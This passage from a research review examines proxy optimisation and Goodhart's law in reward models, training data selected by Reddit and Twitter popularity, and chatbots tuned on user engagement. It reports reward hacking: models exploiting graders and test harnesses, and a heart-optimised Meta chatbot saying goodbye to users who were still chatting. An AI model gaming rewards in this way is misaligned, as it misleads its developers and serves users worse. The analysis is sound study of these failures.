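In their experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the researchers recorded the best gain possible with each amount of data. For the smallest proxy model, the square root of log M explained 99% of the variation, against 80% for the square root of M and 57% for M itself. Plain log M did almost as well, so the precise form is again uncertain, but the returns clearly diminish fast. In the formula, raising pM from 1,000 to a million increases the maximum gain by only about 38%. The main appeal of users' reactions is their volume,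 and on this evidence more volume helps less than one might expect. Aouad and colleagues also used a gold model in place of people, and leave a test on human preferences to future work.

In 2022, Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the curves might no longer hold once models could. But Lambert describes models that now exploit graders and test harnesses instead of solving the task.

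### Proxies that leave something out

Even a proxy with no noise at all can fail if it omits something that people value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a theorem about this. A state of the world has several attributes that a person cares about, and the theorem makes these assumptions:

- The person's utility is continuous and rises with every attribute.
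- The attributes compete for limited resources, so that beyond some point raising one means lowering another.
- The proxy is continuous, rises with every attribute that it includes, and omits at least one.
- The optimiser eventually pushes the proxy as high as it can go.
- For any level of utility, the feasible states that reach that level form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, a big enough change in any direction is either impossible or bad.

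If an omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimisation will eventually push the person's utility to or below any given level, however low. The proof starts from the state with the highest proxy score among all feasible states above that level. Lowering the omitted attribute a little frees resources for an attribute that the proxy includes, which raises the proxy score. The optimiser must therefore end up outside the states above that level. The condition that an omitted attribute can fall far enough is also necessary, since without it some incomplete proxy would avoid this outcome.

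Their example is a content feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, their squares can add up to at most 100, and the proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. Suppose the feed starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement quality and 7 each for diversity and well-being, so utility is 16. Optimising the proxy could take the feed through a state with 5 of everything, where utility reaches its maximum of 20. The feed would end with about 7.1 each for revenue and engagement quality and nothing for the other two, which lowers utility to 14.1. The proxy rises from 2 to 10 to 14.1 over the same three states, so it keeps rising after utility starts to fall.

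The loss in this example is modest because pushing diversity below zero would free no further resources. Loss can be unlimited only if the optimiser can keep trading away an attribute that the signal omits. The theorem also describes only the end of the process, not when the decline starts. If a chatbot can still become both friendlier and more accurate, it need not sacrifice one for the other, and a developer who stops training at that stage may never encounter the problem.

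### Rare, enormous errors

The normal distribution in the best-of-100 example makes very large errors extremely rare. Suppose instead that a tenth of forum posts are excellent, and that these get 30 votes while all others get 10. One post in 1,000, whatever its quality, goes viral and gets 1,000 extra votes. If a developer keeps posts with more than 20 votes, 99% of them are excellent. If the developer raises the threshold to 500, only viral posts remain, and 10% of them are excellent, the same share as in a random sample.

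*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a given size shrinks more slowly than any exponential function, as happens with financial returns. Suppose the error is independent of true value, meets a technical condition slightly stronger than heavy-tailedness, and has a sufficiently heavier tail than true value does. Then, as the threshold rises indefinitely, the average true value of what passes it returns to the overall average. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds, compatibly, that if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scorers. If the error is normally distributed, it finds only a very weak Goodhart effect.

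A KL penalty does not solve this. Suppose one response in 100 million gets a proxy score above 10,000 by mistake. A language model that learned to produce such responses once in every 1,000 replies would raise its average score by at least 10. The KL divergence would be only about 0.01, compared with 0.64 for picking the best of four, because 999 replies in 1,000 would be the same as before. If scores followed a standard normal distribution, the original model would produce such a response so rarely that the same change would need a KL divergence of about 50,000. Kwa and colleagues show that with a heavy-tailed proxy, the score can rise without limit while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero, and average true value, if it is light-tailed, ends up no better than the original model's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, and present it as a possible result of training under a KL penalty,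 not an inevitable one.

Their evidence from real reward models is fairly reassuring. They examined the scores that two open reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts, some random and some written by a chatbot, and most of the distributions looked roughly normal. They also searched for token sequences with extremely high scores. If 1% of replies had used the highest-scoring sequence they found, the average score would have risen by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13. A stronger search might have found a sequence with a higher score.

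For engagement signals, the danger probably depends on whether the score has an upper limit. Meta's thumbs-up classifier outputs a probability, which cannot exceed 1, and that limit rules out this particular failure. Raw vote totals have no such limit, and when early votes attract later ones, the effect of early luck can multiply. But in the music experiments the best songs rarely did badly, which suggests that popularity is not all luck.

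Even when error is light-tailed, harder selection can stop helping if the error depends on true value. If error is light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, harder selection should raise true value indefinitely. Yet Gao and colleagues saw it fall. Kwa and colleagues suspect that in practice the error depends on the value. In their example, true value is standard normal, and the error has variance 4 for responses within one unit of average and is zero for all others. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every true value. But nearly all the highest proxy scores go to middling responses, because error can raise only their scores, and under extreme selection the expected true value returns to zero. The dependence is simpler in the flattery example, where the error is f²/4 and is therefore largest where the proxy is highest.

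### When harder selection is safe

Weak selection usually stays on the rising part of the curve. One A/B test between two models, or one choice among four replies, applies little pressure, and a signal that points in roughly the right direction will probably help. But the effect depends on how far the model moves in total. Each of Han and colleagues' best-of-four selections was mild, but each update started from the model produced by the last one, so the changes added up.

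Stronger selection is also safe if the error is light-tailed and unrelated to true value, as in the best-of-100 example. Random variation in votes may come close to meeting these conditions when people vote independently. Voters' taste for flattery does not, because it causes the same error in every flattering reply.

Measuring again during training can help as well. Gao and colleagues work out what their reinforcement learning formula implies if developers replace the reward model k times, covering a distance of d/k with each one:

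R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The extra term, βd log k, moves the peak k times further out and makes it k times higher. This result is derived rather than measured, and it assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. The researchers expect it to fail when k is very large. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that regular updates to the proxy can guarantee improvement if the optimiser wastes no resources and moves slowly relative to the updates, and if each new proxy covers the attributes that currently matter most to the person.

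That last condition is hard to meet, because someone has to know what currently matters most. Fresh votes reveal when a high score was partly luck. If new readers scored the winner from the best-of-100 example, its average would drop from 5.61 to 1.12. Fresh hearts can also correct a reward model that has begun to mispredict them. But users who enjoy flattery will reward it again in the next round, and a new reward model will learn that they do. To find out that f has passed 2, the developer needs a measurement that is closer to the user's considered preference than hearts are.

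## Which training texts are chosen by votes and popularity, and are models better for it?

OpenAI used Reddit votes to choose training text for GPT-2 in 2019, several years before chatbots had a thumbs-up button. Some open datasets still rely on a filter trained partly on Reddit votes. In measured results, choosing text by votes has made models anywhere from clearly better to much worse, depending on what people were voting on and how developers used the votes.

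### From popular links to a definition of good text

Much pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that contains a lot of boilerplate and spam. Paying people to sort through it would be extremely expensive. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-2, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) instead collected web pages from Reddit links that had received at least 3 karma, which is roughly upvotes minus downvotes. They took this as a rough sign that other users had found the link "interesting, educational, or just funny". The resulting dataset, WebText, drew on 45 million links and contained slightly over 8 million documents after cleaning.

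This is a mild use of votes, because the threshold removes links that almost nobody liked but treats a page with 3 karma the same as one with 30,000. People also voted on the link, and some presumably never read past the headline.

OpenAI trained GPT-3 partly on WebText2, an expanded version of WebText. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), WebText2 made up less than 4% of the available text but supplied 22% of the training examples. Training went through WebText2 2.9 times on average but covered less than half of the Common Crawl text. OpenAI also filtered Common Crawl by its similarity to reference texts that included WebText, which cut it from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes, or about 1.3% of the original. *The Pile* (2021), an open dataset, relied on Reddit even more heavily. Its developers filtered their Common Crawl text with a classifier whose only examples of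 good text came from OpenWebText2, a public dataset built in the same way as WebText.

Every page in WebText had received at least a few Reddit votes. But developers can train a classifier to recognise pages that resemble WebText, then apply it to billions of pages that no Reddit user has voted on.

### How a classifier spreads one community's taste

The best-documented filter of this kind comes from Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, a benchmark for comparing ways to select training data. It uses fastText, a very simple type of classifier that learns a weight for each word and each pair of adjacent words. If w is the average weight across a document, the document's score is

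P(good) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w))

The researchers trained the classifier on 200,000 examples of "good" text and 200,000 random web pages. Half of the good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a largely synthetic collection of instructions and answers for training chatbots. The other half came from Explain Like I'm Five (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Each ELI5 example was a question followed by its highest-scoring answer. The answer needed a score of at least 5 and the thread at least three comments. The researchers then used the classifier to score the web pages in their pool and kept the top 10%.

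Suppose a plumber's website explains why pipes freeze. No Reddit user has voted on the page, but it contains many words and phrases common in ELI5 answers, so it probably gets a high score. A council notice with the same facts in official language may well score too low to be selected. The full pool contains 200 billion documents, or about two million for every ELI5 thread in the classifier's training data.

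The classifier learns to distinguish popular answers from random web pages, not from unpopular answers on the same forum. An ELI5 answer that voters disliked would probably still get a high score, because it shares most of its vocabulary with the answers they liked. The classifier therefore selects web pages mainly for their similarity to the forum's subjects and style, and only slightly for the qualities its voters preferred.

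Different communities also give very different filters. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) rebuilt the classifier from the same sources and found well-formed text among its lowest-ranked documents. The paper suggests this is because news articles are common on the web but largely absent from ELI5 and OpenHermes. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) found that the largest sources in OpenWebText, another public copy of WebText, are news sites such as the BBC and the *Guardian*. A news article could therefore be an example of good text for one Reddit-based filter and rank near the bottom in another.

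### DataComp-LM's gains

Li and colleagues compared filters by training a new model on each filter's selection, with the same recipe and amount of text. The models in the table had about 7 billion parameters and were trained on 138 billion tokens. "Core" is an average over 22 tasks, rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, where guessing scores 25.

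| Examples of good text for the classifier | Core | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes and ELI5 | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| OpenWebText2 | 34.7 | 25.0 |
| No classifier | 38.3 | 25.4 |

The OpenHermes and ELI5 filter helped more at a higher learning rate, raising Core from 39.7 to 44.1 and MMLU from 25.5 to 38.3. The researchers then trained a model of the same size on 2.6 trillion tokens, mostly from the filtered set but with added code and mathematics. It scored 64% on MMLU, 6.6 percentage points above the previous best model trained on open data, and took 40% less computation to train. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66% but took 6.6 times as much computation as the new model.

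A classifier trained partly on upvoted answers produced these large improvements. But the filter trained on OpenWebText2, which depended most directly on votes, had the lowest Core score in the table, below even the run with no classifier. The successful filter combined ELI5 with synthetic chatbot data, so the comparison doesn't show how much either contributed. It also didn't include a version trained on low-scoring ELI5 answers, which would show whether the votes mattered. The safest reading is that text resembling clear answers to questions is good for training. Votes may have helped to find such text, but the forum's rules and purpose probably explain much of why its answers are clear.

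Benchmarks also consist largely of questions, so they may favour models trained on question-and-answer text. Li and colleagues considered a related worry, that a model trained on the filtered text only learns early some of what instruction tuning would teach it later. They found that their model still benefited from instruction tuning and kept most of its benchmark performance afterwards.

Other developers soon adopted the approach. Li and colleagues list Nemotron-CC and OLMo 2 among the projects that built on their benchmark or methods. *GneissWeb* (2025), an open dataset, uses the DataComp-LM classifier itself, alongside a second one trained on synthetic data and on text that a language model had rated as educational. *MiniCPM4* (2025), a family of small models, uses its own classifier, whose examples of good text include ELI5 and OpenHermes as well as teaching materials, synthetic textbooks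 and selected web pages. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes the method as scaling well and performing strongly. In *GneissWeb* and *MiniCPM4*, however, Reddit votes play a smaller part in defining good text than they did in 2024.

### Filtering too hard

Li and colleagues got a Core score of 41.0 by keeping the top 10% of documents, compared with 39.8 for the top 15% and 38.7 for the top 20%. But stricter filtering is not always better. In *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, Gao (2021) tested a classifier trained to distinguish OpenWebText2 from ordinary Common Crawl text. Gao trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on six selections, which discarded between 41% and 93% of the documents. Every selection contained 40 gigabytes, so the model trained with the strictest filter had as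 much text to learn from as the others.

Average accuracy on 13 tasks rose at first, then fell as the filter became stricter. On almost every task, a less heavily filtered model did best. Gao attributes the decline to regressional Goodhart, but the paper's second experiment suggests a more specific cause, the loss of particular kinds of text. Gao estimated that the share of text resembling books stayed roughly constant until the filter discarded about 60% of documents, then dropped sharply. Text resembling medical abstracts began to disappear even earlier.

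Books and medical abstracts are hardly low-quality text, but they don't look like the pages that Reddit users link to. A mild filter removes mostly rubbish, which is unlike either kind of text. Once most of the rubbish is gone, a stricter filter removes decent texts too, and keeps those most like the pages Reddit users link to. This also makes the training data less varied.

The best threshold depended on the task, and Gao does not expect the exact figures to hold for other classifiers. *DataComp-LM*'s results are compatible with this, since its filter used different examples of good text and its researchers tested only three thresholds.

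### Whose writing these filters favour

Gururangan and colleagues asked which writers a filter of this kind leaves out. They rebuilt GPT-3's quality filter as closely as OpenAI's description allowed, using equal amounts of Wikipedia, books and OpenWebText as examples of good text. They applied it to 910,000 articles from newspapers at 1,410 American high schools. School newspapers suit the purpose because they are all the same kind of publication, and researchers can match each school's location to census data.

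Articles from larger schools, and from schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas, got higher scores. Each factor had a modest effect after the researchers controlled for the others. The average score rose by one percentage point with any of the following:

- a 14-point increase in the share of the county's population that is urban
- a 17-point increase in the share of local adults with a degree
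- a doubling of local home values
- a quadrupling of the number of students

The regression predicts that schools in an entirely urban county will score about 11 points higher on average (6.9 + 2.4 + 2.0) than schools in an entirely rural one, if 40 percentage points more of the urban county's adults have degrees and its homes cost four times as much. But the regression explains only 14% of the variation between schools, so many rural schools will outscore many urban ones.

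Subject and style mattered more. Among opinion pieces, an article entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher on average than one about food, and one about sport scored 25 points higher. Doubling an article's length added 9 points, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5.

The researchers found little sign that these preferences tracked any other kind of quality, which would have made them easier to defend. The filter gave articles from unreliable and reliable news outlets about the same scores. Its scores for English-language exam essays correlated at only 0.12 with the examiners' marks, and the essay question predicted the score far better than the mark did. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than both Pulitzer-winning non-fiction and amateur fan fiction.

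Reddit votes are responsible for only part of this, because they determined just a third of the filter's good examples. That third was fairly narrow. In OpenWebText, 1% of the websites supplied 75% of the documents. Gururangan and colleagues cite 2016 survey figures in which 71% of Reddit's users were men and 59% were between 18 and 29. The researchers did not train models on the filtered text, so they did not measure how a model changes when it learns from fewer rural or informal writers.

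### Votes on answers to the same question

Developers can avoid some of these problems by comparing only answers to the same question, although the older answer has still had more time to collect votes.

Older comments have more time to collect votes, and the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, released by Stanford University researchers in 2023, uses a simple rule to account for this. It contains about 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments on the same post, and treats the higher-scoring comment as better only if it was written later. Suppose one comment gains 5 votes an hour for ten hours and another gains 10 an hour for two hours. The older comment leads by 50 to 20, although readers like the newer one more. The dataset excludes this pair because the lead could be due to timing alone. It would include the pair if the newer comment overtook the older one, because the newer comment would have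 won despite having less time to collect votes.

The rule discards doubtful pairs instead of correcting their scores, which is simple and requires no estimate of how visible each comment was. But it addresses only one source of error. A late comment can still score higher because of herding, or because readers enjoyed a joke more than an explanation. And an excellent answer that is posted first and keeps the highest score can never be the preferred comment in a pair.

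In *LLUMI*, Kim, Ajit and colleagues (2026) used votes to train a model that helps people write supportive replies on r/SuicideWatch, Reddit's suicide-support forum. They gathered over 310,000 pairs of posts and comments. They first fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on about 42,500 well-rated replies, then applied direct preference optimisation, using comments in the top 2% by score as good replies and those in the bottom 15% as bad ones. Each good reply was compared with a bad one from the same thread, and their scores had to differ by at least 15 points, which ruled out near-ties.

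The researchers also added pairs in which a popular human comment was the good reply and the model's own draft was the bad one. The final set had just 4,390 pairs. Participants recruited online then rated replies from 1 to 5 on five qualities, without being told to consider votes. The table shows the model's average ratings after training on votes.

| Quality | Reddit replies | GPT-5-nano | LLUMI |
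|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | 3.68 | 4.62 | 4.50 |
| Empathy | 2.93 | 4.27 | 4.36 |
| Connection | 2.69 | 3.87 | 3.98 |
| Practical guidance | 2.28 | 4.39 | 4.04 |
| Safety | 3.15 | 4.52 | 4.47 |

LLUMI did far better than the Reddit replies on every quality and about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5-nano on most. GPT-5-nano was clearly ahead only on readability and practical guidance. The researchers then trained LLUMI further on 675 pairs derived from the participants' ratings. In a second round, GPT-5-nano's lead in practical guidance was no longer statistically significant. Progress between the rounds is hard to judge, because the Reddit replies also scored differently the second time. Their average for connection, for example, fell from 2.69 to 1.94.

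A small model that an organisation can run on its own computers is valuable for conversations this private. But these ratings don't show how much the votes contributed, because the human evaluation did not include the original 7-billion-parameter model. That model had already been trained to follow instructions and may have written good replies before it learned from any votes. GPT-5-nano did about as well without this training. The training pairs also treated popular Reddit comments as better than the model's drafts, yet participants rated Reddit comments well below the finished model.

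The project's other component revises a reply someone has written. Participants preferred its version to the original in 82% of comparisons, but this provides little evidence about votes because the component learned from GPT-5-nano's revisions.

Kim and colleagues note that upvotes may reflect visibility, writing style or what feels good to bystanders, rather than what helps the person in distress. They chose this forum partly for its strong moderation and supportive norms, and warn that votes from a community that rewards cruelty could teach a model to be cruel. Their participants were also bystanders, so neither the votes nor the ratings measured whether a reply helped the person who asked for support.

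### The "brain rot" experiment

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, tested what happens when a model learns from text that is popular and easy to consume. The name comes from a slang term for the supposed effect of too much trivial online content on people. From a million public Twitter posts, they selected two sets:

- "Junk" posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 interactions (likes, reposts, replies and quotes).
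- "Control" posts had more than 100 tokens and no interactions at all.

Each set contained about 1.2 million tokens. The researchers mixed the two sets in different proportions and continued pretraining four existing models on the mixtures for three passes. They then briefly instruction-tuned every model so that failures to follow instructions would be less likely to distort the results.

The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B. ARC-Challenge is a set of difficult school science questions, which the model answered after a prompt to reason step by step. The long-context score averages 13 tasks that involve finding or combining information in a long text, including the common-words task. The last column measures how far the model goes along with harmful requests, so lower is better.

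| Share of junk posts | ARC-Challenge with reasoning | Long context | Common words | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No posts added | 77.2 | 93.9 | 91.8 | 61.4 |
| 0% | 72.1 | 89.7 | 83.7 | 68.0 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 | 83.3 | 68.6 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 | 61.8 | 89.0 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 | 62.7 | 90.6 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 | 52.3 | 88.8 |

Performance mostly fell as the share of junk rose, so a single odd training run is unlikely to explain the result. But a 20% share did very little damage. The other three models, all from the Qwen family, were less sensitive. Going from no junk to all junk lowered their ARC-Challenge scores by 6.7, 4.5 and 3.9 points, compared with 14.9 points for Llama 3 8B.

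Xing and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini sort posts by content, labelling sensational or superficial ones as junk. Training Llama 3 8B only on the junk posts lowered its ARC-Challenge score from 76.6 to 67.7. Replacing a fifth of them with better posts was enough to prevent this drop, so this kind of junk did less harm than the short, popular kind.

#### Skipped reasoning and partial recovery

After the junk training, 84% of Llama 3 8B's wrong answers to science questions contained no reasoning, according to GPT-4o-mini, which classified the errors. The same was true of more than 70% of the errors in the other conditions, so the junk posts appear to have made an existing failure more common. This may be because a model that learns to predict very short posts will tend to write briefly.

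If the model had only picked up a habit of brevity, reminding it to reason should have restored its accuracy. But when the researchers had it criticise and revise its own answers, its error rate went up. Criticism from GPT-4o-mini worked much better and, after six rounds, brought the rate of skipped reasoning close to the original model's. However, GPT-4o-mini, the stronger model, was also supplying facts and logic, so this doesn't show that the weaker model had kept its ability.

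More instruction tuning repaired only part of the damage. The researchers increased it from 5,000 examples to 50,000, which contained 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk posts. This narrowed the model's gap to the original from 20 points to about 17 on ARC-Challenge, and from 23 points to 9 on the long-context tasks. Further pretraining on clean web text was less effective than instruction tuning. Some damage remained after every treatment they tried, although these treatments were tiny compared with the original training.

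#### Popularity or length?

The main test can't separate the effect of popularity from that of length, because the junk posts were both popular and short. Xing and colleagues therefore repeated it on Llama 3 8B, selecting posts by one criterion at a time. Selecting for popularity lowered the ARC-Challenge score by 16.6 points, compared with 10.0 for shortness. Shortness did slightly more damage on the long-context tasks (16.9 points, compared with 13.7) and raised the score for harmful requests much more (28.6 points, compared with 6.4).

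Popularity thus seems to do harm of its own, at least to reasoning. The number of likes is not in the training text, so the popular posts themselves must differ from the unpopular ones in some way. In the main test, the junk posts were angrier, more negative and more often about the person posting than the control posts. They were just as varied in vocabulary and contained fewer duplicates. The researchers think the differences in tone may explain the harm, but they have not tested this.

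#### How much of the decline comes from popularity?

Even the control group scored lower than the original model on ARC-Challenge, at 72.1 compared with 77.2. Further training on any text can disturb what a finished model has learned. The control posts are also an unusual comparison, because hardly anyone would train a model only on long posts that nobody liked. Two further controls, with the same amount of text and the same training, help readers judge how large the effects are.

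| Text added to Llama 3 8B | ARC-Challenge with reasoning | Long context | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| Long posts with no interactions | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| Ordinary web pages | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
| Random posts | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Short, popular posts | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

Training on ordinary web pages lowered the ARC-Challenge score by 10.6 points, more than half of the 20-point drop that followed training on junk. Training on random Twitter posts accounts for about three quarters of the drop on long-context tasks. A developer who has already decided to train on Twitter would want to compare popular posts with random ones. Compared with random posts, short, popular posts lowered scores by 9.6 points on ARC-Challenge and 5.4 on the long-context tasks. These losses are substantial, but much smaller than the full drops after training on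 junk.

The size of the effect also depends on the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model. When the rate was cut to a tenth, the long-context gap between the all-junk and control models shrank from 18.7 points to 4.3. When it was raised tenfold, even the control model's score fell sharply, to 40.3.

Xing and colleagues also gave the models a personality questionnaire. Llama 3 8B scored 75.7 for psychopathy after junk training, 39.7 after control training and 2.2 before either. This result deserves little weight because the score did not rise steadily with the share of junk, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored about 1 or less whether its training data was all junk or had none.

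The experiment is also small. Llama 3 8B was first trained on about 15 trillion tokens, some 12 million times as many as each set of posts contained. The posts had a large effect partly because the model was trained on them last, with little other text mixed in. In ordinary pretraining, far more other text would dilute them. The researchers say that they did not aim to simulate pretraining from scratch and that their results may not apply to other platforms. The four main models had between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. After the extra training, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 scored about 5 points lower on ARC-Challenge without step-by-step reasoning. It was compared only with the original model, so some of the drop may have come from the extra training itself.

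### Why votes can help in one place and harm in another

Votes improve a training set if useful texts pass the threshold more often than other texts do. More exactly,

odds that a selected text is useful = odds before selection × (pass rate of useful texts / pass rate of other texts)

The same procedure for selecting training texts by votes can produce very different results on different sites. Suppose that two sites each have 100 texts, of which 20 are useful for training. On a question-and-answer forum, half of the useful texts and a tenth of the others get enough votes to be selected. That gives 10 useful texts and 8 others, so about 56% of the selection is useful. On a site where people mostly vote for jokes and outrage, 5% of the useful texts and 20% of the others are selected. That gives 1 useful text and 16 others, so only about 6% of the selection is useful.

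This ratio depends partly on what people are voting on and how developers group the texts. ELI5 readers vote on attempts to explain something, so even an answer they like for its charm will probably contain an explanation. On Twitter, people can like a post for its humour, author or politics, none of which makes it more useful for teaching a model to reason. If developers compare two answers to the same question, a popular topic or large audience raises both scores, but ranking all posts together, as the "brain rot" experiment did, gives famous authors and heated subjects an advantage.

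The strictness of the threshold also matters. WebText's threshold of 3 karma and ELI5's threshold of 5 mainly exclude text that readers ignored or disliked. The threshold of 500 interactions excludes about 97% of Twitter posts, and those that remain were probably selected more for whatever makes posts spread. But a low threshold doesn't guarantee good results. OpenWebText2 consists of pages that met one, and a classifier trained on it still selected worse text than Li and colleagues got without a classifier, probably because resemblance to those pages is a poor measure of quality for the whole web.

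Developers can test a selection method on a smaller model before committing to a full training run. Li and colleagues found that the ranking of ten selection methods at 1.4 billion parameters closely matched their ranking at 7 billion, with a correlation of 0.96. The smaller runs took about a fifteenth of the computing time. Such a test measures whether a selection raises benchmark scores. It would not reveal that articles from rural schools had become rarer in the training data unless someone also measured that.

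## What happened when companies trained chatbots on their users' behaviour?

Companies that run chatbots can record how people react to their own model's replies, so they don't need to rely on forum votes. Several have published results from live products. Selecting on a signal usually increased it, but often changed the chatbot in other ways too, such as making it say goodbye to people who weren't leaving.

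### An early test at Chai

Chai runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Irvine, Boubert and colleagues trained small reward models on the app's logs to predict how users would respond to a reply. The chatbot wrote four replies to each message, and the app showed the one the reward model scored highest. This changed which reply the user saw but not the chatbot's parameters.

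The researchers compared three reward models over thirty days, each with a separate group of new users. The first predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, the second whether the user would keep the reply instead of asking for a new one, and the third whether the user would do both. The table shows changes relative to a group whose chatbot had no reward model. Retention is the share of users who were active on day 30.

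| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User keeps the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Selecting for continued conversation lengthened chats the most but improved retention the least. The gap in retention is larger than the margins of error, about 4.5 percentage points on each figure. Chai's result is compatible with the two-selves model of Kleinberg and colleagues, in which visits can get longer without the user gaining anything, although Irvine and colleagues did not ask users what they thought of the replies. Asking for a new reply may also just be a clearer sign of dissatisfaction than not replying, since people also stop chatting for unrelated reasons.

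Conversation length depends on more than the text, too. When the researchers delayed each reply by one second, conversations became 3% shorter.

### Hearts and goodbyes

At Meta, Han and colleagues used hearts to train the model itself. They trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in every version. Meta then randomly assigned its chatbot's users to the three versions.

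| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts received | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Violations in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The larger increase is 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. Its 95% confidence interval is about 19% to 37%. The interval for the smaller increase is about 1% to 19%, so hearts probably rose in that version too, but by an uncertain amount.

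Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret because the scores come from a Bradley–Terry reward model, in which only differences between scores are meaningful. If two replies differ by 0.25, the average gap between the first and last versions, the formula implies that an annotator would prefer the higher-scoring one about 56% of the time. For a difference of 0.07, the gap between the first two versions, it implies 52%. By this measure, the 0.3 version was noticeably less helpful and the 0.1 version only slightly so.

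The most visible change was in tone. Replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The researchers found that their heart predictor was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones and considered it useful mainly for tone and style.

Users often give a heart as they leave, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The user's decision to leave probably caused both the goodbye and the heart. The reward model learned only that the two went together, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye to users who were staying. The 0.1 version answered one user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting. The 0.3 version repeatedly wished a user a fantastic rest of the day while the user typed gibberish.

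Both versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. A question invites another message, and users tend to give heart reactions to the last message in a conversation. Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only in the 0.3 version, where the goodbyes became repetitive. But the 0.1 version also said "bye" nearly three times as often as the original, so the lower weight reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

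Goodbyes account for little of the increase in hearts, though. The share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, an increase of about 2.1 percentage points. Even if these extra messages had twice the usual chance of a heart, they would raise the total by only about 2%. Most of the 28% increase must have come from something else, probably the warmer tone.

Predicting hearts more accurately would not have solved this. Across ten earlier models, none of which Meta had optimised for hearts, the average predicted score correlated at 0.95 with the actual change in hearts. For the two new versions, the average prediction rose by 18% and 33%, which is within the margin of error of the real increases in hearts. But hearts don't show whether a conversation ended too early or a reply was less helpful, so Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when a reply also scores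 well on helpfulness.

Chai's most direct signal, whether the user continued the conversation, would have had the opposite effect. Selecting for this discourages goodbyes and encourages questions, even when the user has nothing left to discuss.

### Fifteen versions of Meta's AI characters

Nie and colleagues spent more than a year improving the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They built seven versions before the public launch in July 2024 and eight afterwards. In each round they started with logged conversations, trained new reward models, applied rejection sampling and ran a week-long A/B test. Annotators compared replies by how engaging they were. After supervised fine-tuning, the developers also applied direct preference optimisation and reinforcement learning.

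During training, predictions of whether a user would give a thumbs-up or send another message helped to rank candidate replies, but the main score came from annotators' comparisons. In a small study, both predictions correlated highly with that score, so they may not have changed many rankings. Nie and colleagues do not report an A/B test that isolates the predictions' effect.

Users' behaviour mattered more in two other ways. It supplied the prompts, and fresh ones helped considerably: reinforcement learning on prompts from the latest model's conversations gave 10.6% more engagement depth than the same training on prompts from older models' conversations. User behaviour also decided whether a version counted as an improvement. Meta used two measures for this:

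- Breadth is the share of periods in the test week in which a user engaged, averaged over all users in the group.
- Depth is the average amount of engagement, such as messages sent, among users who engaged at all.

The table compares each version's results after launch with those of the version it was meant to replace. An asterisk marks a change too small to distinguish from zero. The last two columns show how often the reward model scored the new version's reply higher, first on prompts from real users and then on prompts from internal testing.

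| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, users' prompts | Win rate, internal prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4%* | +3.5%* | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4%* | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.1%* | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4%* | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

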